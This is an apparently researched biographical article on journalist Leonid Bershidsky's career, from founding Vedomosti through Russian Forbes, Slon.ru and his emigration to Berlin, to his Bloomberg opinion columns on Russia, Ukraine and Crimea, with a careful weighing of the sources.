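# Leonid Bershidsky's career in journalism, from founding editor of Vedomosti to Bloomberg

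## How did Bershidsky become the first editor of Vedomosti, and what did he build there?

Leonid Bershidsky, a Russian journalist born in Moscow in 1971, was the first editor-in-chief of Vedomosti, a business daily that first appeared in September 1999. He later published the Russian editions of Newsweek and Forbes and founded the website Slon.ru. He moved to Germany in 2014. According to Meduza's *Leonid Bershidsky is putting AI into Bloomberg’s newsroom* (2026), he now translates and writes fiction, and works at Bloomberg on bringing AI into the newsroom.

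### The Russian press in the 1990s

When Bershidsky entered journalism as a young man, the Russian press had lost its Soviet state funding and was looking for other sources of money. Badly paid reporters and struggling media companies took money for articles that readers would mistake for news. The practice was common by August 1994, when the Los Angeles Times (1994) called it the Russian media's "dirty little secret" and reported a going rate of $300 at some newspapers.

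Larger sums came from the oligarchs, businessmen who had grown very rich in the sell-off of state property and used their wealth in politics. Two of them, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, had big interests in television. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Bear's Tale Makes Russian Media's Fur Fly* reported in early 1997 that all three main channels sided with President Boris Yeltsin's administration, though the newspapers were still politically mixed. During the 1996 election, many respected journalists had promoted unverified stories about Yeltsin's Communist opponent, some gladly and some on their owners' orders. Afterwards, the oligarchs who felt short-changed used their outlets to attack business rivals and the government. Ilya Yablokov, a media researcher who tells this history in openDemocracy's *So long, Vedomosti! What happened to Russia’s leading financial media*, says these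 "media wars" lasted two years. In *Power Lost and Freedom Relinquished*, which draws on interviews with thirty-five leading journalists and media managers, Schimpfössl also blames journalists' own low ethical standards and lack of solidarity.

Kommersant, which Vladimir Yakovlev had started for the new commercial class, was the existing source of business news. Hartog (2017) recounts in *The Story of Vedomosti* that by the late 1990s it was broadening into a general newspaper. In *Find it out, write it down, get it out there*, his 2025 remembrance of his former employer Derk Sauer, Bershidsky says Kommersant could not fill more than two pages with business news. Bershidsky was a competitor, but he and Hartog agree that there was a gap in business coverage.

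### From California to The Moscow Times

In 1993 Bershidsky gave up his university studies in California and went home to Moscow. In *No Illusions Left, I'm Leaving Russia*, a farewell column of June 2014, he explained that European governments had signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and he dreamed that Russia would join. He wrote this about twenty years later, when he was about to emigrate and wanted to make a point about lost hopes, so he may have simplified his motive in hindsight.

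By 1994 Bershidsky was at The Moscow Times, a free English-language daily for the city's foreigners. Its founder in 1992 was Derk Sauer, a Dutch magazine editor and former Maoist who had come to Moscow at the end of the Soviet period. Sauer's publishing house, Independent Media, soon made most of its money from glossy magazines, including the Russian edition of Cosmopolitan. According to Bershidsky's memoir, the only source for this story, Russians on the newspaper had to write in English and earned half of what the foreigners did. He represented them on the workers' committee and demanded equal pay from Sauer, who shrugged and told him that life was not fair, but equalized the salaries within two years.

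The Moscow Times' *'Inform and Inspire'* (2025), a colleague's tribute to Sauer, credits him with bringing two practices to Russian journalism at Vedomosti: separating news from opinion and requiring two independent sources for a news story. Sauer later set up a training school for Russian reporters inside the paper.

Biographical summaries of Bershidsky also list early work for The Philadelphia Inquirer and Newsweek, and a period editing a weekly, Kapital. Neither of his two autobiographical pieces mentions the work for the American publications, which remains unconfirmed. Two sources confirm that Kapital existed, but neither identifies Bershidsky as its editor. The Moscow Times tribute is by a journalist who worked there under Sauer, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The Maoist who brought glamour to Moscow* (2025) describes it as the forerunner of Vedomosti, though as a daily. The next firm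 date in Bershidsky's career is April 1999, when he was business editor of The Moscow Times and the owners of a new, still unnamed paper announced that he would edit it.

### Three owners and a budget for thirteen

Accounts differ on who first had the idea for Vedomosti. In an oral-history interview, The Russia Program's *Derk Sauer*, Sauer describes visiting the chairman of the Financial Times in London and then the chairman of The Wall Street Journal in New York. Both were intrigued but did nothing, so he proposed that they join the project together and share any failure. In *A funeral for a media hero*, Tony Robinson (2025), a former Moscow correspondent of the FT, says he drew up an editorial plan while on sabbatical in Italy and took it to the FT's chief executive, who sent him to Sauer. The head of Pearson, the FT's owner, then telephoned her counterpart at the Journal. A report from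 the time, *FT joins rival to launch Russian newspaper*, differs somewhat from both accounts. Thal Larsen (1999) had heard that Pearson and the Journal's owner, Dow Jones, each approached Independent Media separately. Sauer and Robinson agree that the two rivals joined forces because neither wanted to take the Russian risk alone.

Sauer also says that he saw his opportunity when Berezovsky bought Kommersant. The dates make this doubtful. Jamestown Foundation's *OPTIMISTS* (13 September 1999) calls that purchase recent, but Robinson had moved to Moscow in August 1998 to work on the new daily. The sale probably gave Sauer a selling point for a paper he was already planning. It was a very good one, because Kommersant's editor, Raf Shakirov, had lost his job on 5 August, a month before the launch, as Jamestown Foundation's *EDITOR OF KOMMERSANT SACKED* reported.

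Robinson arrived in Moscow just as the rouble collapsed, and had to talk Pearson out of cancelling. He argued that devaluation would make offices and salaries cheap. Sauer similarly reasoned that in a crisis nobody else launches anything and billboards cost very little.

The partners announced their plan in April 1999. According to Writers Write's *New Russian Business Daily Announced* (1999), Independent Media, Pearson and Dow Jones would each own a third and send two directors to a six-member board. Sauer would be publisher and managing director. Bershidsky, who was 27, would be editor, working with two senior men from the foreign partners. Robinson, as consulting editor, would be in charge of how the paper used material from the FT and the Journal, and Frederick Kempe of The Wall Street Journal Europe would be supervisory editor.

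None of the participants explains why Bershidsky was chosen, but his distance from the Soviet press is a plausible reason. Bershidsky says neither Sauer nor the partners wanted journalists with Soviet habits in charge, and Sauer and Robinson both describe the same policy in hiring. He was a business editor who had spent his twenties working in English under Sauer's rules. Robinson, who worked out the details of the paper with him, remembers him as "brilliant but acerbic". Sauer remembered him as even younger than he was, at "like 23 or something".

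The budget was modest for a national daily. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the partners had committed $10 million over three years, which matches the analysts' estimate that Thal Larsen had printed in April. In April the partners were aiming for a circulation of about 20,000, rising to 30,000 over three or four years. By September their goal was 60,000 within a year, compared with 117,000 for Kommersant before its sale. Sauer recalls that Vedomosti started at about 30,000 and grew to around 100,000, but he gives no dates for the growth. If he is right about the start, the paper opened well above the April plan and at half the September target.

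In his best-known story about the founding, Bershidsky told Sauer that the budget would pay for only 13 people, too few for a daily, and Sauer fired him on the spot. Sauer never mentioned it again, and Bershidsky kept working, reaching the launch as editor-in-chief with a team of 30. The April announcement put the staff at 20, which neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 13 but suggests that the newsroom outgrew its first plan. In another story, police arrested Bershidsky's deputy, Alexander Gordeyev, after a street fight on the day the three men were to fly to Zurich for the first board meeting. Sauer demanded that Bershidsky dismiss Gordeyev, Bershidsky refused, and Sauer dropped the matter. The only source for both stories is a eulogy in which Bershidsky's theme was that Sauer gave people second chances, so he had reason to choose stories that fit.

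The first issue came out on 7 September 1999, as Independent Media's *Vedomosti Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary* confirms. Sauer had taken the name from Peter the Great's news bulletin so that the paper would sound centuries old, and he printed it on pink paper like the Financial Times. Yablokov credits Sauer and Bershidsky together with the billboards around Moscow, which said that any oligarch could buy the newspaper at a kiosk.

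Before the launch, Robinson writes, Sauer had secured six months of guaranteed advertising from a group of friendly oligarchs. They could not buy the paper, but they helped fund its first six months. Whether that mattered would depend on how the newsroom covered them.

### The rules and the people who tested them

In his first editorial, Bershidsky wrote that Vedomosti would stay independent of political influence, partly because its foreign founders had no other political or financial interests in Russia. People could pay to place compromising material and planned leaks in the Russian press, and he warned that anyone who tried to plant them in Vedomosti might see the attempt backfire, because the editors would tell readers who stood to gain from the story and how.

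The newsroom followed a set of internal rules that the staff called the "Dogma". According to openDemocracy, reporters could not accept trips from advertisers or from the people they covered. They kept quiet about investigations in progress, made clear where their information came from and backed their statements with facts. The advertising department did not tell them when it signed a contract, and Sauer did not know what they were investigating. The opinion page was wholly separate from the news pages, and news editors did not know what the next day's opinion section would cover. Yablokov considers this separation a first in post-Soviet journalism. Sauer adds that every source had to be named or at least known to the editors.

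It is hard to say how much of this was Bershidsky's work. In 2017 he told Hartog that the staff had read the foreign partners' rules "and saw how they stuck to them". In his memoir he gives the partners formal credit but says that the rules were really Sauer's. This is plausible, since two of the basic rules had been in force at The Moscow Times since 1992. Meduza (2020) names Tatyana Lysova, who joined in 1999 and later succeeded Bershidsky, as a co-author of the written text, while Yablokov attributes it to the first generation of senior editors as a group. Bershidsky ran the newsroom in which the rules became routine, which is a solid achievement but doesn't show that he invented them.

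Within two days of the launch, Sauer told Hartog, he had "a rabid Pyotr Aven on the phone". Aven, a banker at Alfa-Bank, disliked something the paper had printed about the bank, though Sauer did not say what. At any oligarch's paper, the owner could have responded to such a call by pressuring the editor, but Sauer said that his biggest role as publisher was to protect the journalists. Lysova remembered later pressure as a mixture of intimidation, bribes and threats to have her sacked, and Hartog reports that the newsroom would not compromise.

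There was at least one exception. According to openDemocracy, Bershidsky recalled in 2012 that he had once broken his own principles and stopped an investigation that would have damaged Sauer's business. Yablokov had the impression that Bershidsky still regretted it. The remembrance of 2025 omits this but includes a happier story about the same conflict of interest. Some six months before Bershidsky left, Sauer called him in to say that a jewellery company, the biggest advertiser in the glossy magazines, wanted Vedomosti to write about its business. Bershidsky objected that the jewellers disclosed nothing except the openings of their boutiques, and Sauer told him to go and find the information.

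Bulat Stolyarov, a reporter, wrote a full-page article. The tax authorities raided the company the next day, and the jewellers withdrew millions of dollars of advertising from Sauer's magazines. Lysova, by then the editor, suffered no consequences. Bershidsky tells this story as proof of Sauer's integrity, and the outcome supports him. But it began with a publisher passing an advertiser's wish to the newsroom, which the rules existed to prevent. Together with the investigation that Bershidsky stopped, it suggests that the separation held well against outsiders like Aven but was weaker when Sauer's own income was at stake.

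### Two versions of his departure

Bershidsky writes that Sauer fired him a second time, three years after the first dismissal, and that he deserved it because, although the paper was now making a profit, he was burned out and could not take it any further. The usual account is that he left Vedomosti in 2002 to study at INSEAD, a business school in Fontainebleau, near Paris. He did earn his degree there, according to his author's biography, Kyiv Post's *Leonid Bershidsky*.

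The two versions could both be true. Sauer probably dismissed Bershidsky in a way that both men could truthfully present as a departure for INSEAD. Sauer lent him the money for business school, later employed him again on the magazine SmartMoney, and then wrote off most of the debt, which he would hardly have done if a quarrel had ended their relationship. The dates also fit. According to Independent Media's *Tatiana Lysova Is Russian Media Manager 2008*, Lysova became publishing editor in the spring of 2002 and editor-in-chief that December, a little over three years after the first issue.

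Bershidsky doesn't say whether he had already applied to INSEAD when Sauer fired him, or went there because of it. The dismissal, the burnout and the loan all come from his memoir, which he published after Sauer's death. So does the claim that Vedomosti was already profitable in 2002; Sauer called the paper a great financial success but did not say from when. Bershidsky's story is more believable because it does not flatter him. To protect his reputation, he could have mentioned only the business school.

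### What became of the paper

The foreign ownership on which Bershidsky had based his first editorial lasted another thirteen years. Sauer sold Independent Media to the Finnish group Sanoma in 2005. In 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia passed a law capping foreign stakes in media companies at 20 per cent. Sanoma, Dow Jones and Pearson all sold their stakes in 2015, the last two citing the law, as DW's *'Vedomosti' foreign shareholders retreat* reported. They sold to Demyan Kudryavtsev, a former chief executive of Kommersant. In 2017 Bershidsky told Hartog that the foreign partnership was "the skeleton of Vedomosti's identity" and complained that the paper was no longer transparent. There were reports at the time that the purchase had hidden backers, which Kudryavtsev denied. Later reporting gave Bershidsky's complaint more weight. The Bell's *The end of the road for Vedomosti*,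 from June 2020, says that the state oil company Rosneft had controlled the paper through a chain of debt since 2017. That month a new owner confirmed Andrei Shmarov as editor-in-chief, although Shmarov had admitted to censoring articles on the instructions of Kremlin officials and, Yablokov writes, had told the staff that he had never read the Dogma. Five deputy editors resigned within hours of his confirmation.

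## What did he do in publishing, banking and online media between 2002 and 2014?

Between leaving Vedomosti and emigrating, Bershidsky usually changed jobs after two years or less. He went from business school into magazine publishing, then into a bank, and then founded a website. Press reports and company notices give dates for most of these moves but seldom his reasons for leaving.

### Two magazines for Axel Springer

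Axel Springer, the German company that publishes the tabloid Bild, entered the Russian market in 2003. According to Zhegulev's *A Lannister with debts*, it obtained licences for two American titles, to be published as the weekly Russian Newsweek and a Russian edition of Forbes. Bershidsky became the publisher of both. He ran the business side, as Sauer had at Vedomosti, while other people ran the newsrooms.

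Alexander Gordeyev, the deputy Bershidsky had refused to dismiss at Vedomosti, edited Newsweek. The editor of Forbes was Paul Klebnikov, an American of Russian descent who had written a hostile book about Berezovsky. *Forbes Russia Is Losing Its Independence. Should the World Care?* (Osetinskaya, 2018) includes Bershidsky in a "truly brilliant" founding team, along with Klebnikov and the business editor Maxim Kashulinsky. Osetinskaya later edited the magazine, so she knew its reputation well, but she does not say what each founder contributed.

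Forbes Russia first appeared in April 2004. A month later, its list of the hundred richest people in Russia caused a furor (RFE/RL, 2004). Russian Newsweek was probably on sale by that summer. News reports from July 2004 already describe Gordeyev as its editor, and the title of a press-digest item from January 2005, *Leonid Parfyonov Takes Over Russian Newsweek* (Kuzin, 2005), implies that Parfyonov, a television journalist, had a predecessor. However, *Russian Newsweek, Citing Costs, Closes* (Von Twickel, 2010) dates the launch to late 2004 and names Parfyonov as the first editor.

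Russian Newsweek had an official print run of 50,000 and won praise for its reporting, but never made a profit. Analysts put its losses at about $500,000 a year, and Axel Springer closed it in October 2010. Its last editor, Mikhail Fishman, told RFE/RL (2010) that the reasons were purely economic and that the advertising market had deteriorated. A newsroom source told von Twickel that the billionaire Mikhail Prokhorov had turned down the magazine after failing to get the Kremlin's approval. Prokhorov's spokesman said this claim was not credible. The two explanations could both be right, since the losses explain why Axel Springer wanted to be rid of the magazine, and a blocked sale would explain why it closed the magazine instead of selling it.

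Forbes carried a lot of advertising, and after Newsweek closed, it became the main source of income for Axel Springer's Russian company. It was also an obvious target of the 2014 law on foreign ownership. Zhegulev writes that people called the law the "Vedomosti and Forbes Law" because it seemed to be aimed at the publishers of those two titles, both of which Bershidsky had helped to launch.

Axel Springer sold Forbes Russia in October 2015 to Alexander Fedotov, who owned a small group of glossy magazines. The head of Axel Springer's Russian company had ruled out selling to Demyan Kudryavtsev, the buyer of Vedomosti, reportedly because of his reputation. In 2018 an article about a billionaire disappeared from the printed magazine. The editor put it on the website, and Fedotov's company responded by locking the staff out of the site and cutting off the electricity in their office, according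 to Osetinskaya.

### What he said about Klebnikov's murder

Bershidsky had left long before then, but he was still the publisher on the evening of 9 July 2004, when gunmen in a passing car shot Klebnikov near the office. Gordeyev, whose newsroom was in the same building, ran out and spoke to him before he died. Klebnikov said he did not recognise the gunman and had no idea why he had been shot.

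Bershidsky gave news agencies differing comments on why Klebnikov might have been killed. Interfax quoted him as saying that Klebnikov recently "had not dug up anything sensitive", a quotation RFE/RL repeated on 10 July. In a Reuters report, which the Yabloko party's website reproduces as Gazeta.ru's *American editor of Russian Forbes magazine killed* (2004), he said he could offer "no realistic version of why this happened". He added that Klebnikov had been an investigative journalist for 17 years and "probably had plenty of enemies".

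On its own, the Interfax quotation suggests that Klebnikov's journalism had nothing to do with his death, while the Reuters one suggests that it probably did. The two are compatible, because the first is about his recent work and the second about his whole career, and Bershidsky may well have said both in the same weekend. But the Interfax quotation alone could mislead readers, since investigators and colleagues had little doubt that the murder was connected with Klebnikov's journalism. They would not guess whether the cause lay in Forbes Russia or in his other projects.

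The claim that there was nothing sensitive was too strong even for what the magazine had already printed. Besides the rich list, it had published an investigation in April into the oil company Surgutneftegaz and a firm that traded its oil. Berezovsky told The Moscow Times, in *Forbes Editor Klebnikov Shot Dead*, that this touched on President Vladimir Putin's closest circle. Berezovsky was an enemy of Putin and had sued Forbes over Klebnikov's reporting, so he is a poor witness to the motive for the killing. But others also thought the subject was delicate, and some people on the rich list had resented the publicity.

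Bershidsky also knew less about Klebnikov's work than his position might suggest. Irina Silayeva, the head of Axel Springer's Russian company, said that Klebnikov did not tell anyone what he was working on. In the first days after the murder, relatives and associates said they knew of no dangerous investigation. A week after the murder, the Associated Press (2004) reported that, according to the book publisher Valery Streletsky, Klebnikov had begun to investigate the 1995 killing of a television journalist. Bershidsky's remark to Interfax is consistent with the earlier statements, and is better read as an account of what he had heard than of what Klebnikov was doing.

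There may also have been a commercial side to it. Silayeva said nothing the magazine had printed gave grounds for an attack, and both executives had staff and advertisers to reassure. Still, Bershidsky's more cautious comment to Reuters has held up, because nobody had found out who ordered the murder by the time Axel Springer sold the magazine eleven years later.

Silayeva announced that Forbes Russia would continue publication. "I would not like for the magazine to close," Bershidsky told The Moscow Times, adding that Klebnikov would have wanted it to continue. Kashulinsky took over as editor and stayed for seven years.

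### Back to Sauer's company for SmartMoney

Bershidsky left Axel Springer between that summer and the beginning of 2006. Silayeva left in 2005, but there is no evidence that the departures were connected. He then returned to Independent Media, which Sanoma owned by then.

SmartMoney, a business weekly, began publication on 13 March 2006 with the same foreign partners as Vedomosti. Bershidsky was editor-in-chief, and Gleb Prozorov, the publisher, ran the business side. Independent Media's *Launch of SmartMoney* lists Vedomosti email addresses for both men. The company planned to publish analysis of politics, science and culture as well as companies, with the magazine's Russian staff writing 80 per cent of the content. Vedomosti already gave its readers daily business news, so the company wanted the weekly to offer them serious analysis that was also entertaining.

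In his memoir of Sauer, Bershidsky mentions SmartMoney only in passing, in the same sentence as the write-off of most of his business-school debt. This makes the write-off sound like part of a deal to get him back, but Bershidsky does not say it was, and it could equally have been a gift. Sauer did not give his own account of it in the interview he recorded about his career.

Bershidsky edited the magazine for little more than a year. By its second anniversary, in March 2008, Alexander Malyutin was editor-in-chief. Independent Media's *SmartMoney Has Turned Two* reports that the staff told guests at the anniversary breakfast that their typical reader was a male corporate manager earning $3,000 to $8,000 a month. He wanted to advance in his company, but also to start his own business and invest his savings.

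The magazine was then redesigned. In Independent Media's *A Business Magazine Should Have a Different Look*, Mikhail Doubik explained that the old look no longer matched the contents and made it hard to attract readers from the company's other publications. He also described the market for weeklies as stagnant. The first design dated from Bershidsky's time, so Doubik's comments about it are a mild criticism of what Bershidsky left behind, though Doubik was also promoting the new design.

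### From the bank to Slon.ru

In 2007 Bershidsky left journalism for finance. The financier Alexander Vinokurov invited him to join KIT Finance, an investment bank, where he became a managing director. In investment banking that title usually denotes a senior rank, not the head of the firm, and the wording in his Kyiv Post biography, "worked as managing director at", fits that meaning. His duties there are unclear. He had a business degree and had run two magazines as businesses, so the move was less odd for him than for most editors.

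The more lasting result of the job was his connection with Vinokurov. In February 2009 Bershidsky announced a new website, Slon.ru, which opened on 18 May. Vinokurov and the media manager Natalya Sindeyeva were its main shareholders. Bershidsky also had a stake and was both editor-in-chief and executive director. It was the first time he had held the editorial and business jobs together, since the rules he worked under at Vedomosti had kept them apart.

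*Slon*, Russian for "elephant", is named after the parable in which several blind men each touch a different part of an elephant and disagree about what it is. The site's writers promised to show readers the whole animal. They published analysis and opinion, mainly about business, economics and politics, and one Russian news site covered the launch under a headline about a business "opinion factory".

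Bershidsky was starting an online publication in the middle of an economic crisis, and he recruited experienced magazine people he knew. Gordeyev joined him for the third time. Yuri Granovsky had been a deputy editor at SmartMoney, and Dmitry Kuznets came from Russian Newsweek. The journalist Olga Romanova was another early recruit.

Within a year, in the spring of 2010, Bershidsky's team began turning the site into a platform for experts, modeled on Slate, the American online magazine of commentary. By mid-April the Russian press was reporting that half the newsroom was leaving because of the new format.

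Management's reason for the change was therefore editorial. It wanted specialists to write for Slon.ru themselves. The staff who departed reportedly left because of the same change. A site that relies on outside experts has less work for staff reporters and editors, and people who had joined to produce journalism had good grounds to object. It is less clear whether they left on principle or because the new plan had no room for them. Money may also have been a factor, since outside contributors can cost less than a full newsroom, but neither side is on record as saying so.

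Slon.ru survived the departures. In the same week that they were reported, Butyrka-blog, a prison diary published on the site, won the online vote for best blog in The BOBs, an international competition. That September, Slon.ru won information site of the year in ROTOR, a Russian internet contest. The prizes show that readers had noticed the site, but they don't settle whether the new format was better, because the diary had started before the change and the second award covered a year that included some of the old newsroom's work.

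On 18 February 2011 Bershidsky announced that he had left as editor of Slon.ru, less than two years after its launch. No reliable source explains why. Yuri Saprykin became editor-in-chief in March. Kashulinsky, who had taken over Forbes Russia after Klebnikov's death, also moved to Slon.ru that spring. In June The Moscow Times (2011) still called Bershidsky the editor of Slon.ru when it quoted his doubts about the new management of the newspaper Izvestia, but that title was almost certainly out of date.

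Vinokurov continued to pay for independent media, within limits. By 2013 he also owned the television channel Dozhd and the magazine Bolshoi Gorod. That April he wrote that Bolshoi Gorod would have to cut its monthly spending from $350,000 to $200,000 at most, raise money from its readers or close, according to The Moscow Times' *Bolshoi Gorod Magazine Must Cut Costs or Close* (2013). Slon.ru began charging for subscriptions in the summer of 2014 and took the name Republic in November 2016. The Russian authorities labelled its publishing company a "foreign agent" in 2021. The editor at the time, Dmitry Kolezev, replied that all its money came from subscribers. Of the publications Bershidsky helped start in these years, Republic went furthest in ending its dependence on advertisers and wealthy owners, though it did so after he had left.

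### Books, and two jobs in Ukraine

In 2010, while still at Slon.ru, Bershidsky took charge of business books at Eksmo, Russia's largest book publisher. The new job may help explain why he later left the website. It is unclear how long he stayed at Eksmo or which titles he commissioned.

He also wrote detective stories set in the world of art and antiques. *Rembrandt Must Die* and a novel about a Stradivarius violin came out in 2011, and *Eight Fabergé* followed in 2012.

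In October 2011 the Russian press reported that he would become a consultant to Focus, a Ukrainian magazine. The following year he edited Forbes.ua, the website of the Ukrainian edition of Forbes. He had earlier helped to bring the Forbes brand to Russia.

No reliable source gives the date or reason his Ukrainian work ended. It is also unclear whether his consultancy at Focus had ended when he started at Forbes.ua. The author's note in the Kyiv Post, written for Ukrainian readers after he had moved to Berlin, mentions Vedomosti, the Russian Forbes, Slon.ru, Eksmo and KIT Finance, but neither of his jobs in Ukraine.

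## Why did he leave Russia, and what did he write for Bloomberg's opinion pages?

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. That June, Bershidsky announced in The Moscow Times that he would move to Berlin within days. He was already a columnist for Bloomberg View, Bloomberg's commentary section (renamed Bloomberg Opinion in 2018), and he continued the column from Germany.

### The farewell essay

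Bershidsky had come home in 1993 because he hoped Russia would join the European Union, and the annexation ended that hope. He wrote that even Ukraine would now get in before Russia did, so he could no longer expect to become a European citizen in his own country.

His most concrete argument was about tax. In Germany he would pay 40 per cent of his income instead of 13, but he did not want to stay in Russia and "pay a single kopek for Crimea", because "stolen goods are stolen goods". He gave the same reason in a later column, *Russia is not dying from a brain drain*.

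He had also given up on the Russian media, which he thought should protect the weak from the strong. He saw a mainstream that ran from the pro-Kremlin television presenter Dmitry Kiselyov to Dozhd, an intellectual channel that, in his view, nobody watched. Dozhd belonged to his old backer, Vinokurov. Bershidsky did concede that some of the outlets he had helped to create were still independent. According to *Immigrant Song* (2017), a post attacking him on the blog The Russian Reader, he gave a more practical reason on the Russian website 72.ru, saying that he no longer saw any point in launching big media projects in Russia.

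He wrote that it would be "ridiculous" to call himself a political refugee, because nobody had harassed, expelled, arrested or imprisoned him. He said he was not really an economic migrant either, given the German tax rate. He proposed the name "disillusioned emigrants" for a new wave of Russians who were leaving because the country had changed course. He believed that most of them had motives like his, but offered no evidence beyond his own case. By his own account, many of the dozens of articles he later read about Russia's brain drain cited the phrase.

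Bershidsky did not mention in the essay that he already had work he could do from Berlin, although the author's note named Bloomberg View. Having that work made it easier for him to leave, but it doesn't make his reasons less sincere.

### The column from March 2014

Bershidsky was writing for Bloomberg by March 2014, at least ten months earlier than some biographical summaries say. *In Ukraine, Echoes of the Anschluss* (2014), his column dated 2 March, compared Russia's conduct in Ukraine with Hitler's takeover of Austria in 1938. Jakobsen (2014), a professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, discussed the column in a Norwegian article two days later, which confirms the date. Bershidsky may have written for Bloomberg View before that, but this is the earliest column with a firm date.

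He began with the internet rule that whoever first mentions the Nazis loses the argument, and said he had never expected to make an exception for his own country. He then quoted Hitler's announcement that Germany would not tolerate persecution of Germans in Austria, had sent in troops, and would let the Austrians decide their future in a plebiscite. Crimea held its own referendum on 16 March, two weeks after he wrote this.

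Bershidsky's emphasis had changed by 27 March, when he argued in a column that Ukraine could have averted the crisis by letting Crimea vote on secession under strict international observation. He saw no case for keeping a territory by force if the majority there wanted to leave, and warned Spain not to make the same mistake in Catalonia. The principle is reasonable, but his account of Crimea assumes that Russia would have waited for an internationally observed vote.

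That summer he wrote about Russia and Ukraine, at times almost daily. The Japan Times carried many of the columns and summarised them on its website. On 29 July he warned that Russians would have to pay for Putin's confiscations and annexations, starting perhaps with the $50 billion that an arbitration court had just awarded to shareholders of the dismantled oil company Yukos. A month later he wrote that Moscow's denials of involvement in eastern Ukraine were becoming surreal. On 5 September he urged the United States and Europe to back Putin's seven-point peace plan. He thought the Ukrainian army was about to lose to far better Russian troops, and that the plan would at least prevent that.

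Bershidsky also wrote about American politics. In May 2016, according to The Japan Times, he suggested that Donald Trump's campaign could be a sign that future races would go to whoever had the best stand-up routine. In March 2017, he argued that Trump's critics were copying Putin by making pariahs of Russian diplomats, since Putin had treated foreign ambassadors that way first. The Japan Times ran that piece under the headline "Putin invented this toxic ambassador game."

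In *No, Europe Isn't About to Break Up*, from autumn 2017, he argued that Western European states were "too fat to fail". Catalonia had just declared independence, but he considered the declaration symbolic and pointed to Belgium, which had remained united despite a similar secessionist movement. By June 2018 his byline, as in *Trump's Leadership Isn't Just About Tantrums*, described his subject as "European politics and business", but he wrote about much more.

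### Crimea, Catalonia and the charge of leniency

Bershidsky's most criticised column, *Why Catalonia will fail where Crimea succeeded*, appeared on 4 October 2017, days after Catalonia's independence referendum. He argued that neither Catalonia's vote nor Crimea's could show what the public wanted, because the organisers had no proper voter rolls and had settled on the result in advance. He wrote that Crimea had seceded only because Russia supplied overwhelming force, and that the Catalans would fail because nobody would do the same for them. He was now less sympathetic to the Catalans than in 2014, and thought Spain would be wrong to accept international mediation.

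His critics objected mainly to one passage denying that Crimeans had voted at gunpoint. He wrote that no Russian soldiers were present at polling stations and that there was "no armed pressure on Crimeans" to turn out or to vote a certain way.

In *The Only Thing Catalonia and Crimea Have in Common Is the Letter C*, Diane Francis called this "moral equivalence run amok". Francis, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy think tank, wrote that the Russian military had occupied Crimea's institutions and soldiers with Kalashnikovs had intimidated the population. She also quoted Jakub Janda of the European Values Think Tank in Prague, who accused Bershidsky of lying. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, cited Human Rights Watch reports that armed units had abducted and attacked activists and journalists.

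The Atlantic Council published Bershidsky's answer, *Setting the Record Straight on Crimea*. He pointed out that his columns could get him jailed in Russia, where the activist Rafis Kashapov had received a two-year sentence in 2015 for denying, as Bershidsky did, that Crimea was Russian. Francis had cited a report on a Russian government website as putting turnout at no more than 30 per cent, with only half of those voters in favour of annexation. Bershidsky corrected her: the report gave one official's estimates, based on unnamed local sources, of 50 to 80 per cent turnout in the city of Sevastopol and 30 to 50 per cent elsewhere, with majorities for annexation in both. He said that such wide ranges supported his point that nobody knew what Crimeans wanted.

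He retreated on intimidation without admitting it. In October he had written that there was no armed pressure, but now he said it was "unclear" whether Russian troops or local gangs had intimidated many voters. He also mentioned the murder of a pro-Ukrainian activist and the crackdown on pro-Ukrainian television. His critics were right about this, because a vote is not free when soldiers have seized the parliament and installed the prime minister who is organising it, even if they stay out of the polling stations. Bershidsky had described both events in his original column.

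He didn't answer another objection, from John Herbst, a former US ambassador to Ukraine. Bershidsky had written that the later fighting in eastern Ukraine confirmed that the government had been too weak to hold Crimea. Herbst told Francis that Ukraine had been close to retaking the east in August 2014, until Russian troops entered and defeated its forces. Bershidsky himself had written on 1 September 2014 that elite Russian airborne units had opened a second front against the Ukrainian army, which supports Herbst's account.

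The blog The Russian Reader accused him more broadly of writing "apologies for the current Russian regime". The blogger's main example was a September 2017 column mocking the Committee to Investigate Russia, a new American group involving the actor Morgan Freeman and the director Rob Reiner. The blogger agreed that the committee sounded pointless, but complained that Bershidsky deplored American hostility to Russia without admitting that Russia's rulers had provoked it. In an update, the blogger called Bershidsky's emigration a ruse to plant a pro-Putin journalist at a Western news agency, and offered no evidence except the columns.

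Stephen Komarnyckyj, a translator of Ukrainian literature, criticized a later Bershidsky column in an article for Byline. After Russia seized Ukrainian ships in the Kerch Strait, Bershidsky wrote that Russia was willing to "flout its international obligations", but also that the incident showed how far Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, would go to stay in power. Komarnyckyj considered the second point useful to the Kremlin, though he conceded that some Ukrainian journalists had made it too. He also tried to link Bershidsky to Ukraine's deposed president, Viktor Yanukovych, through UMH, a Ukrainian media group that Bershidsky had advised since 2011. An associate of Yanukovych had owned UMH "at one point", but Komarnyckyj did not say when, so the link is weak. He also complained that Bershidsky called Yanukovych "better than Putin" in 2012, but a remark unfavorable to Putin is odd evidence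 of sympathy for the Kremlin.

Bershidsky also wrote many columns against Putin. The Moscow Times' list, *Articles by Leonid Bershidsky*, covers roughly 2018 to January 2020. In that period he wrote that a vast body of evidence pointed to Russia in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. He also grouped Russia with the oil dictatorships of the Middle East and described Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as the only kind of threat Putin had reason to fear.

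In his farewell essay he had said that he was "not very good at taking sides", because every party to a conflict has some truth on its side and the weakest usually has a little more. The columns mostly fit that description. In looking for Ukraine's share of the blame, he sometimes understated how far Russian force had determined events, but the columns do not support the claim that he was an apologist for Putin, whose annexation of Crimea he condemned from the start.

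### Propaganda, privacy and driverless cars

Bershidsky recognised early that propaganda could spread through social media. In March 2015, in *Russia is hacking your social media news feed*, he warned that propagandists no longer had to persuade news organisations to run their stories, because they could plant them on the platforms where the public and journalists now found information.

After the 2016 American election, when Russian manipulation of Facebook became a political scandal, he was more cautious in judging its effects. In early 2018 he feared that the indictment of Russian internet trolls would leave both Americans and Russians less free. At the end of that year he wrote that it was still unclear whether the Russian campaign had worked. In late 2019 he called on the West to measure its effect, because the old methods for testing political advertising did not work for internet propaganda.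 These views are consistent with his 2015 warning, since a campaign can be real without changing many votes.

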